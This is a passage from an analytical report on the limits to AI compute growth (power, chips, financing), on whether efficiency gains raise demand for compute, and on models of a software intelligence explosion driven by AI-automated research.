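Planned sites in Epoch AI's data imply slower growth, from 1.5 million to 3.7 million by January 2028, which is a doubling about every 11 months. Developers could announce larger sites or expand existing ones, but they could also fall behind schedule.

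Developers can connect several sites for one training run, so a power shortage at a single site does not cap the run's size. The total power supply is a harder limit to avoid. If the power needs of leading machines keep doubling every year from Colossus's 300 megawatts in March 2025, a single machine will need nearly 10 gigawatts in early 2030. AI chips worldwide already draw tens of gigawatts, comparable to the power use of New York State.

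Grid capacity also affected a forecast in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). In the first version, two of the three scenarios needed an unreasonable amount of power for all their training runs in 2030, so the researchers assumed less investment in the final scenarios. Electricity is therefore more likely to slow growth in the total number of chips than to stop the largest runs.

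### Chips and memory

An AI chip needs logic circuits for the arithmetic, high-bandwidth memory to supply them with data, and advanced packaging to join the two closely. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's supply of this memory and packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of the most advanced logic supply.

Limited packaging capacity held back AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025. The shortage eased as TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that does the packaging, nearly doubled its monthly capacity during 2025, from 35,000–40,000 wafers to 65,000–75,000.

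Memory became the main constraint. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that the shortage will probably last through 2027 and that all three major suppliers have effectively sold out. Demand has risen partly because newer chips carry more memory. Blackwell Ultra has about twice as much as the H200. The four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about two-thirds of the increase. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, one of the suppliers.

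AI chip designers can get more advanced logic by outbidding makers of phones and personal computers, so a shortage raises the price of AI chips before it limits their number. Taking the entire supply would give designers about eight times as much as they had in 2025, but further growth would require new factories. Epoch AI expects logic to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years as chips such as Nvidia's Rubin move to a newer manufacturing process.

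Memory and packaging limit the number of chips more directly, because AI already uses nearly all of the supply. But output can rise quickly when manufacturers add capacity and designers move to better chips. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI.

The computing power of chips sold grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips.

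### Construction time

Developers can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about 2.1 years, according to Epoch AI. If the record for computing capacity keeps doubling every seven months, it will grow about 12-fold in that time. A developer who wants to hold the record when a site opens therefore has to plan for about 12 times today's largest capacity. Construction delays postpone growth without limiting how far it can go.

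Companies can shorten the wait by building at several sites at once. For example, Anthropic arranged to use five sites whose developers already controlled scarce resources such as land with a large power connection.

### Money

In November 2025, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, although its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders have since provided or committed nearly $50 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), with about $35 billion for more than a gigawatt of TPU systems and about $15 billion for data centres.

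A separate company borrows money to buy the TPU systems, leases them to Anthropic for five years and uses the lease payments to repay the lenders. Broadcom has agreed to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of this debt pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support pays 8.5%, partly because its lenders are repaid later. Google provides similar support for the data-centre leases.

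Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. The Information, a technology news site, has instead described capital as the emerging bottleneck, citing an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive that one gigawatt can cost up to $50 billion.

Anthropic is a favourable case for lenders because its annualised revenue passed $47 billion by May 2026 and they could rely partly on Google and Broadcom, which profit when Anthropic uses more TPUs. But Google and Broadcom cannot back unlimited debt. The large cloud companies also have less cash to spare, since capital spending at five of them was on course to exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter of 2026.

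For now, tight supplies and lenders' doubts mostly raise prices. The hourly price of renting GPUs rose about 30% in early 2026. A lasting shortfall in AI revenue would be more serious, because companies could no longer justify or finance much larger purchases, even if chips and power were available.

### The road to 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year through 2030. It considered power, chip manufacturing, data and the "latency wall", a limit on speed from unavoidable delays in the computation. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, with power and chips as the biggest obstacles. According to the technology news site The Decoder, such a run would exceed GPT-4 in scale by about as much as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2. In *What will AI look like in 2030?*, a later report commissioned by Google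 DeepMind, Epoch AI also judged that developers could probably overcome each bottleneck it examined.

Whether developers will pay for such a run is a separate question. The 2025 forecast, which Epoch AI adjusted for power, has three scenarios for the largest cluster:

| Scenario | Hardware cost in 2030 | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | Progress disappoints and investment levels off |
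| Median | $200 billion | Training compute grows 4.6-fold a year |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | Investors expect widespread automation |

Spending by 2026 had already reached about the level of the conservative scenario for 2030. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of the New Carlisle site at $35 billion, although that figure may include buildings, which the scenarios leave out. From there, the cost of the largest site would need to grow only about 1.5-fold a year to reach $200 billion in 2030.

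The comparison in FLOP is less clear. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, Colossus 2 could perform about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, ten times the total used to train Grok 4. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in the same time would need about 58 million H100 equivalents, 39 times as many as Colossus 2 has. If the single-site record keeps doubling every seven months, it will reach that level around the end of 2029. At the slower pace of the planned sites, it would take until 2031. But a developer who trained for 8.6 months with 8-bit arithmetic would need only about 11 million H100 equivalents, which a single site would have before 2030 at either pace.

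These calculations assume that a developer uses a whole site for one training run, but there is no public evidence that anyone did so at Colossus 2 in 2026. If the largest runs had kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, the largest run of late 2026 would have used about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, several times what outsiders guess that year's models used.

Developers also held back some training for reasons other than a shortage of chips or power. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that, for safety reasons, it paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until late August.

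In the median scenario, growth in spending on the largest cluster slows from about threefold a year to 20% a year after 2030, as power and chip manufacturing become tighter constraints. If performance per dollar still improved by 49% a year and runs stayed the same length, training compute would grow about 1.8-fold a year.

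## Do efficiency gains reduce the demand for computing power?

Better methods cut the compute needed for a given piece of work. DeepSeek, for example, trained V3 with about a tenth of the compute of comparable models, and many commentators concluded that AI companies would need fewer chips. But better methods also make the work cheaper, so people want more of it. Economists call this response the rebound effect, or the Jevons paradox when it is large enough to raise total use of the resource.

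William Stanley Jevons described the paradox in *The Coal Question* (1865). Scottish ironworks had cut the coal needed for a ton of iron to less than a third of its former amount, yet their total coal consumption rose tenfold between 1830 and 1863. Their iron output must therefore have grown more than 30-fold.

### When does total compute rise?

Total compute is the number of tasks multiplied by the compute per task. If better methods cut the compute per task tenfold, total compute rises only if people ask for more than ten times as many tasks. The price elasticity of demand measures how strongly they respond. With a constant elasticity e, a price that falls by a factor of f multiplies demand by f^e, so total compute changes by a factor of f^(e−1). For a tenfold fall in both compute and price per task, this gives:

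| Price elasticity | Number of tasks | Total compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 0.32 times |
| 1 | 10 times | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 3.2 times |

If the price instead falls because chips get cheaper, each task still takes the same number of FLOP. Total compute then rises 3.2-fold even at an elasticity of 0.5, while spending falls by about two-thirds.

Energy use rebounds less than compute because electricity is only part of the price. If electricity makes up 10% of the cost of an answer, and a new chip halves the energy per operation at the same purchase price, the cost falls by 5%. At a price elasticity of 1.5, demand then rises by 8%, and electricity use still drops by 46%.

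### How fast have prices fallen?

Luke Emberson and David Roodman estimated for Epoch AI in September 2026 that the price of a fixed level of AI performance falls about 13-fold a year. At each date they looked for the cheapest model that could reach a given score, and they counted the tokens it used as well as the price per token. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* reports that the estimate covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, with data from 2023 onward. The rates vary a great deal:

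| Measure | Fall per quarter | Equivalent yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 47% | 13 |
| Games | 39–43% | 7–9 |
| Mathematics | 50–52% | 16–19 |
| Just after a model first reaches a score | 66% | 75 |
| Two years later | 32% | 4.7 |

In the most striking example, OpenAI's o3 answered 81% of the GPQA Diamond science questions correctly in 2025 at about $0.30 per question, and GPT-5.6 Luna matched it in 2026 at $0.0004 per question. Some of the fall in price may come from developers tuning their models to well-known tests. According to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*, prices fell faster on the benchmarks without randomised elements, which guard against such tuning.

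A price can also fall without a matching fall in compute. Emberson and Roodman suggest, but do not test, that the first company to reach a new level can charge extra until competitors arrive. Both greater efficiency and competition probably contributed to OpenAI's price cuts in July 2026. Willison (2026) reports cuts of 80% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 20% for GPT-5.6 Terra, and describes how OpenAI used another of its models to remove wasted steps from the forward pass. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that cheaper Chinese models had put pressure on OpenAI.

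Most buyers do not switch to the cheapest adequate model every month, so they save less than 13-fold. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) fitted list prices per token across the market to each model's capability and the month, from January 2025 to July 2026. The price per token for the same capability fell by about 40% a year, with a range of 10% to 59%. The prices of individual models fell by only 7% a year, because most of the improvement came from new models that offered more capability at similar prices.

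A lower price per token does not necessarily mean a lower price per completed task, because newer models often write more tokens. Zhu could not establish that the price per task had fallen, or that it had changed differently from the price per token. His token counts all come from mid-2026, and he had to apply them to earlier months. They also cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, so his result does not contradict the 13-fold estimate.

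### How strongly do buyers respond?

The best direct evidence comes from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), a study of OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many models. Several companies often sell the same open model there, and their prices change from day to day. Demirer and colleagues compared these price changes with usage and found a price elasticity just above 1 for a given model from a given seller.

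The elasticity for the whole market is probably lower, because if one seller cuts its price by 10% and its sales rise by 11%, some of the new customers have come from other sellers of the same model. Demirer and colleagues therefore doubt that the Jevons paradox operates in the short run. The response could be much larger over several years, because companies need time to build products around cheap AI. Daily price changes cannot capture this slower response.

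They also found that the average price paid per token stayed roughly constant, even though the best models of 2023 had become about 1,000 times cheaper. Many buyers evidently used the savings to move to better models.

### Why rising totals are weak evidence

The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, around 1.5% of the world total, and about 485 in 2025. These figures include ordinary web and business computing as well as AI. Companies plan to keep building, and Alphabet alone expects capital spending of $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026, according to Clubic's *L’IA coûte 725 fois moins cher*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts that spending's growth at fourfold a year.

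An elasticity calculated from these numbers would be too high, because much of the growth in spending had causes other than falling prices. Models became able to do work that no earlier model could do at any price, and investors paid for chips in the hope of future revenue. If Anthropic's spending grows fourfold while the price of AI work falls 13-fold, the company is in effect buying 52 times as much work each year, which implies an elasticity of 1.5. With Zhu's 40% fall in price, the same calculation gives 3.7. Both figures are well above what Demirer and colleagues measured.

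To show that efficiency gains raised the total amount of compute companies bought, one would have to know how much they would have bought without those gains. Jevons's example has the same weakness, because railways and shipbuilding would have raised the demand for iron even if furnaces had not improved.

Limited supply makes the totals even harder to interpret. While chips are scarce, supply determines the total, and other users soon take up any chips that better methods free. A fall in demand would lower rental prices before it reduced the number of chips, and those prices rose in early 2026.

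### The argument that better software raises spending

In an essay responding to the DeepSeek debate, Epoch AI argued that software progress will probably increase spending on compute. It did not base this argument on the Jevons paradox, the idea that using a resource more efficiently raises total consumption of it. Most studies of modern energy use find that efficiency reduces total consumption, and results in other markets vary. More efficient water use has often raised consumption, while better fuel economy in cars has mostly saved drivers money.

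The essay gives two reasons why AI may be more like water. The first is that a better training method raises the performance a developer can expect from a run of any size, which makes very large runs more attractive. This holds only for methods that still work at the largest scales, such as V3's compressed attention and shared experts. Distillation gives developers less reason to train a larger model, because it mainly reproduces abilities that the teacher model already has.

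The other reason is that if AI can replace other inputs, especially human labour, companies will devote a larger share of their spending to it as it gets cheaper. In economists' terms, the elasticity of substitution between AI and other inputs is then above 1. Wages make up about 60% of American GDP and computing hardware about 0.6%, so if AI could do every job, spending on compute could in principle rise 100-fold relative to GDP.

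Epoch AI also points out that compute spending rose more than a thousandfold during a period of rapid software progress. This shows that efficiency gains don't always reduce spending, but it doesn't show how much of the rise they caused. The argument depends mainly on whether AI can eventually replace workers across much of the economy.

### The argument that demand will level off

Personal computers, which Epoch AI's essay also discusses, are the main precedent for a slowdown. The cost of computation fell more than a trillion-fold between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers grew from a negligible share of the American economy in 1959 to about 1% in 2000, then shrank relative to GDP even though computers kept getting cheaper. A person with a good computer or phone gains little from a second one. If AI stayed at the level of a chatbot, nearly everyone would eventually have one that was good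 enough, and the main effect of halving the compute per answer would be to halve total compute use.

Small models could reduce the demand for computing power sooner for routine work. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers use models close to the frontier, while most translation and role-play runs on much weaker ones. If a company moved 80% of its tokens to a model a tenth the size, its compute would fall by 72%, and its usage would have to grow 3.6-fold to bring compute back to the original level. Some small models can also run on a user's own computer, which takes the work out of data centres.

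Buyers have been slower to switch to open models than prices alone would suggest. Open models cost about 90% less than closed ones of similar measured intelligence, yet they handled less than 30% of the tokens on OpenRouter. Agents also increase demand for computing power, since they make many requests to finish one task. Clubic cites a forecast by the research company Gartner that the inference cost of an agent-based process could rise more than fivefold by 2028 despite more efficient models.

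Demand could plausibly saturate for particular uses, such as translating a document, where further improvements to the model soon add little. There is no sign of this yet in the market as a whole, where buyers have kept moving to more capable models and giving them longer tasks.

### Who gains from efficiency?

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish two effects of better methods. The access effect lets more people reach a capability that only large developers could afford before. The performance effect lets every developer get more from its existing budget, so those with the most compute reach new capabilities first.

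The corrected Chinchilla constants show both effects. The table gives the reducible loss of two developers with access to the same methods, one training with 10²⁴ FLOP and the other with 10²⁶:

| Compute-equivalent gain | Small developer | Large developer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.143 | 0.063 | 0.080 |
| 10 | 0.095 | 0.042 | 0.053 |
| 100 | 0.063 | 0.028 | 0.035 |

After a 100-fold efficiency gain, the small developer matches the large one's original loss. The large developer's loss has also fallen, but its lead in loss has more than halved. Methods that save more compute in larger runs would preserve more of that lead.

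Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that this narrowing will eventually leave the biggest spenders with little advantage, even if their compute grows exponentially faster than everyone else's. The gap in loss between a large and a small developer can never exceed the small developer's own reducible loss, because reducible loss cannot fall below zero. If methods improve threefold a year and the small developer's budget stays the same, that maximum halves about every three and a half years.

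Models can still differ widely in what they can do as the gap in their loss narrows. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that scores with a maximum, such as benchmark accuracy, must converge however fast they rise. METR's time horizon has no maximum. A rough estimate from Ho and colleagues' data is that ten times the compute makes the horizon about four times as long, so a developer with 100 times the compute would have a horizon about 16 times as long. If a tenfold gain in efficiency then raises the smaller developer's horizon from 1 hour to 4, it raises the larger developer's from 16 hours to 64, and the difference grows from 15 hours to 60 while the ratio stays the same. Extra compute at inference seems less likely to produce a lasting lead, because *Two AI Metrics Diverged* reports sharply diminishing returns from it even on the time horizon.

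Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, offer a partial test. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model at cybersecurity, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the scores that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card lag frontier models by a year or less on several general measures. The access effect is strong if abilities that once required a frontier model reach home computers within a year.

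These lags do not yet show convergence. If the frontier advances at a steady rate and the lag stays at six months, the gap in capability stays the same size. "Meek Models" predicts that the gap will shrink, but testing this would take comparable measurements over several years. Distillation from the leading models may partly explain why the lag is short.

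## How do compute and efficiency together set the pace of capability gains?

If training compute grows fivefold in a year and software cuts the compute needed for a given result to a third, effective compute grows 15-fold. Capability tends to rise with the logarithm of compute, so the two rates are easier to add as orders of magnitude, or powers of ten. Fivefold growth is 0.70 orders of magnitude and threefold growth is 0.48, for a total of 1.18 a year.

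### Adding the growth rates

The figures below are an illustration, not a forecast. The baseline combines the roughly fivefold yearly growth in frontier training compute since 2020 with threefold yearly software progress, which is toward the low end of published estimates. Two other scenarios slow the growth in compute. In the first, compute grows twofold a year, close to what Epoch AI's median scenario implies for the years after 2030. In the second, the power supply stops growing, so compute grows only because hardware performs 1.34 times as many FLOP per joule each year.

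If compute growth slows, the pace of capability gains depends heavily on how software progress responds. If software progress is independent of compute, it stays at 3x a year. If it is proportional to compute growth, then a fall in compute growth from 0.70 to 0.30 orders of magnitude a year would reduce both to 43% of their old rates, measured in orders of magnitude, and software progress would slow to 1.6x a year.

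| Yearly compute growth | Yearly software progress | Effective compute (orders of magnitude a year) | Share of the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 3 times | 1.18 | 100% |
| 2 times | 3 times (independent) | 0.78 | 66% |
| 2 times | 1.6 times (proportional) | 0.51 | 43% |
| 1.34 times | 3 times (independent) | 0.60 | 51% |
| 1.34 times | 1.2 times (proportional) | 0.21 | 18% |

Capability gains slow less if power is frozen but software progress is independent of compute than if compute growth only slows but software progress is proportional to it. Forecasters therefore need to know how software progress depends on compute at least as much as they need to know how many chips companies will buy.

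If software efficiency improves tenfold a year, Anson Ho's best guess, effective compute starts out growing by 1.70 orders of magnitude a year. If software progress is independent of compute growth, effective compute keeps 77% of that pace when compute only doubles each year and 66% when power is frozen. If software progress is proportional to compute growth, the shares are still 43% and 18%, because both slow by the same proportion. But 43% of this faster pace is 0.73 orders of magnitude a year, nearly as much as in the independent case with software improving threefold a year.

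### A model in which software follows compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue for the proportional case. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A·C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is the compute-equivalent gain from software and E is the compute used for experiments. The function F turns effective compute into a time horizon. A larger β means that new ideas become harder to find more quickly, and a larger λ means that extra experiments help more. (This β is unrelated to the data exponent in Chinchilla's formula.)

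Dividing the second equation by A shows that software's growth rate is proportional to E^λ/A^β. That rate can hold steady only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which requires

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Halving the growth rate of experimental compute therefore eventually halves the rate of software progress. The adjustment takes months when compute is growing quickly and somewhat longer when it is not. If compute stopped growing, software would still improve, but by a smaller percentage each year.

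Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill and colleagues infer that F is a power law, and that

future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

They tested part of this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share methods but differ in compute. A common slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups they compared, and 95% after they adjusted for how well each model balanced size and data. That slope implies that ten times the compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. They inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores, and the gains seemed to level off for the largest models.

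This test supports the link between effective compute and the time horizon. It does not show whether software progress needs compute, because the same straight line would appear if software improved independently of compute. The proportional result comes from the assumption that experimental compute is the only input that limits research. Whitfill and colleagues point out that this assumption also rules out a future in which AI researchers speed up software progress on a fixed stock of chips.

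They applied the formula to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute keeps close to its old pace until about 2028 and then slows:

| Milestone | Effect of the slowdown |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years later |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 2033 instead of 2029 |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years later |

The slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress toward them happens after it begins. Suppose the horizon doubles twice a year until 2028 and once a year after that. A milestone four doublings beyond the 2028 level arrives two years late, and one eight doublings beyond it arrives four years late. The levelling-off may also mean that each extra unit of compute brings a smaller gain than the last. If so, the delay to one-week tasks grows from two years to seven.

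Recent measurements suggest that the nearer dates are too late. The forecast without a slowdown assumes that the horizon doubles about every seven months, but METR has measured a doubling every 89 days since 2024 and a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. A working month is about 170 hours. Reaching it would take 3.4 more doublings, or about ten months at the faster rate. Models would then reach one-month tasks at 50% success before 2028, and the slowdown would not delay them. This is only a rough check because measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The slowdown would still delay more distant milestones.

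Adding human researchers to the model slightly reduces the effect of slower compute growth. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) puts the weight of labour in OpenAI's research at about 0.67, which leaves 0.33 for compute, and λ/β at about 0.95. OpenAI's staff has grown by a factor of 1.6 a year. With these figures, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

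With the same figures, and if hiring continues as before, the two slowdowns in the illustration would reduce progress to about 50% and 28% of its old pace. These results fall between the independent and proportional cases but are closer to proportional. A company that can no longer afford as many new chips may also hire fewer people, which would move the results further toward the proportional case.

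### Why finding better algorithms takes compute

Researchers usually have to train models with and without a new method to find out whether it lowers the loss. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Other ideas, such as reasoning training, would probably have done little for a small model like GPT-2. Consistent with this, experiments took most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024.

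The pace of progress depends on how far extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Dwarkesh Patel estimates that an automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a human, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*. Suppose thinking and coding take half a project's time, and waiting for experiments takes the other half. Making the first half 50 times faster would make the whole project only 1.96 times faster.

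Economists call two inputs complements when more of one helps little without more of the other. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites Whitfill and Wu (2025) on the possibility that AI capabilities and experimental compute are strong complements. If so, a shortage of chips would hold back even very able AI researchers. But a better researcher could reduce the time spent on experiments by choosing more informative tests, finding bugs before a run starts and learning more from small models.

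There is little direct evidence on how much this helps. Ho and Whitfill argue that experiments are the best way to get more of it. For instance, a laboratory could cut the compute of some research teams and compare their progress with that of other teams.

### Lu's argument for repeated doublings

Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, considers a developer whose physical resources stop growing. Lu separates logical compute, the work that an ordinary dense model would need, from the energy used to carry it out:

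power × time = logical compute / efficiency

With a fixed yearly energy budget, only better efficiency can supply the growing amounts of logical compute that further cuts in loss require. If efficiency doubles b times a year, the total compute a developer has accumulated after t years, relative to the first year's supply, is

1 + (2^(bt) − 1)/(b ln 2)

Putting this total into a power law with Chinchilla's exponent of 0.154 gives, after ten years:

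| Yearly gain in efficiency | Accumulated compute | Reducible loss remaining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 times | 69% |
| 1.34 times (hardware trend) | 61 times | 53% |
| 1.68 times (doubling every 16 months) | 350 times | 41% |
| 4 times (hardware trend and threefold software progress) | 790,000 times | 12% |

Without efficiency gains, ten more years of the same effort removes less than a third of the reducible loss, while the hardware trend alone removes nearly half.

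The formula adds up compute from every year, so it is a better fit for a developer who keeps training one model than for one who starts afresh with each generation. Lu's definition of efficiency includes savings from sparse models, which other researchers count as software progress, so a forecaster who adds a separate software rate has to avoid counting those savings twice.

Lu's conclusion follows almost directly from assuming that resources are fixed. For most of the period since 2010, resources grew, and higher spending supplied most of the growth in training compute. Repeated doublings of efficiency become necessary only as that spending growth runs out, and the formula cannot show whether engineers will achieve them.

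### AI researchers on fixed hardware

Whitfill and colleagues assume that only compute limits research. If instead only the supply of researchers limits it, AI systems might improve their own software faster and faster without new chips, which is called a software intelligence explosion. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues that this self-improvement could continue to accelerate even though ideas get harder to find.

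The simple model depends on one number, r, which measures the returns to software research. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, so r is 1 if doubling the effort doubles efficiency and 2 if it quadruples efficiency.

Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so effort accumulates twice as fast. But ideas also get harder to find, and each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. Each doubling therefore takes

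2^(1/r) / 2

times as long as the last. This ratio is 1 when r is 1, smaller when r is higher and larger when r is lower. If the first doubling takes six months, the next ones take:

| r | Second doubling | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 3.0 months | 2.1 months |

If r stayed at 2, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into 21 months, which is physically impossible. As Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* points out, returns must eventually fall, so any acceleration can only be one part of an S-shaped curve.

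The time needed to complete each cycle of the loop also limits growth. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord shows that growth can reach infinity in finite time only if this cycle time shrinks rapidly toward zero. With r at 2, the eighth doubling would take about 16 days, far less than a frontier training run takes now, so developers would need ways to improve models without retraining them from the start. Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential but does not reach infinity in finite time.

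The ratio λ/β in the previous model equals r. Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 0.95 is just below 1, but the threshold is 1 only if chips don't limit research. With their weight of 0.67 for labour, doubling the number of AI researchers on fixed hardware less than doubles total research effort, so r would have to exceed about 1.5. However, the simple model omits that better software makes AI researchers more able as well as more numerous, which could raise research output by more than their number suggests.

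### Does scale-dependence inflate the estimate of r?

Researchers commonly estimate r from past growth rates:

r = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

Here r is the logarithmic growth rate of software progress divided by that of research inputs. If research inputs triple every year, threefold software progress a year gives an r of 1, and tenfold progress gives 2.1. Estimates of r in the literature fall on both sides of 1, but Ho says they are based on software progress of only about threefold a year. Replacing that with his own guess of tenfold makes an explosion look much more likely.

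But Ho thinks this method credits researchers with gains that came from using scale-dependent innovations in larger training runs. On fixed hardware, that source of gains would disappear. Ho concludes in Epoch AI's newsletter that an explosion is less likely than he had thought, although he doesn't think the compute bottleneck is strong enough to rule one out. He puts the chance of something as extreme as five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year at about 15%.

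Tom Davidson, who studies intelligence explosions at the research group Forethought, suggested in a September 2026 essay on data bottlenecks that software might progress only half as fast if training compute were held constant. That would halve r, which he said could very plausibly block an intelligence explosion.

Two months later, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) concluded that the effect is probably small. The argument depends on how much compute grows between measurements. If researchers discover mixture of experts when training runs use 10²² FLOP, but its benefit is measured after runs have reached 10²⁵ FLOP, the measurement includes the effect of 1,000 times more compute. Davidson guesses that AI companies instead compare each year's methods with the previous year's, when compute was only about three times lower.

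In a hypothetical example, a company trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Matching the newer model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, so the apparent efficiency gain is 3.3 times. To remove the effect of scale, the company also trains a model with the 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ FLOP. Matching this smaller model with the 2025 methods takes 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the efficiency gain at fixed compute is 2.5 times.

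On a logarithmic scale, the adjusted gain is 76% of the apparent one, which would lower an r of 1.2 to 0.91. Even this modest correction could therefore turn an explosion into a slowdown when the starting estimate is close to 1. For a company that began with an r of 2, the corrected value would be about 1.5, still well above 1. The numbers are made up, so they show how to do the correction but not how large it is.

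Davidson's reply applies to companies' year-to-year estimates, but it gives less support to public estimates that span a decade and several design changes. It also covers only the value of methods researchers have already found, not the experiments they need to find new ones. Davidson asks companies to publish both calculations, which would show how large the bias is for their own methods.

Ho points out that progress from better data might escape the compute bottleneck, for example if AI systems could build better training environments. In his September essay, Davidson explains why improving data would also get harder. Developers now improve data largely by drawing on human experts and human-built software, but AI systems that surpass people would have to create better examples themselves. They would also invent methods that no human text describes, so their successors would have less material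 to learn those methods from. He expects both problems to slow each step by a similar proportion. If each step would otherwise take less time than the last, progress would start more slowly but still accelerate.

### How strong is the feedback today?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists, replaces the single number r with a chain of effects. Better algorithms raise AI capabilities, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of two elasticities, each of which gives the percentage change in an output from a 1% change in an input. Existing algorithms can also help or hinder the search for new ones, which adds a separate effect. Progress accelerates without any growth in compute or staff if

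effect of existing algorithms + (algorithms → capabilities) × (capabilities → new algorithms) > 1

The first term is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so the total can reach 1 only if the loop through AI capabilities makes up the difference.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the condition holds if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises AI research productivity by at least 15%. Using the speed-ups that AI engineers report, they estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since the launch of coding agents. At 15 points a year, 9% per point compounds to a 3.6-fold rise in productivity a year, and 15% to an eightfold rise. Current feedback therefore seems too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself, but they also find signs that it is getting stronger.

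Both percentages are very uncertain. Engineers may overestimate how much AI helps them, and faster coding does not speed up research by the same factor if experiments are the bottleneck. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They find none of the evidence for bottlenecks overwhelming and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

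The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In September 2026 he estimated that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He relies partly on OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help 86% of the time, and their success rate fell to 80% at a task length of about 15 minutes. METR's comparable task length for Claude Mythos Preview was three hours, on tasks with clearer goals. Naam also points out that, in Anthropic's records, AI took part in more than 90% of research tasks but completed none entirely alone.

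These records are good evidence against full automation in mid-2026, but weaker evidence about the strength of the feedback, because a model that needs occasional help can still make its users much faster. The tasks also differ from METR's, as Naam acknowledges. His shortfall of 5 to 10 times is much larger than the gap between Cunningham and colleagues' figures of 9% and 15%, and public data are not yet sufficient to decide between them.

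Some private data suggest otherwise. According to Noahpinion, METR examined an acceleration in Anthropic's progress in late 2025 and found that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot check this, because the analysis uses Anthropic's internal capability index and other unpublished figures. Even if AI did contribute to the speed-up, the feedback could still be too weak to keep progress accelerating on fixed hardware.

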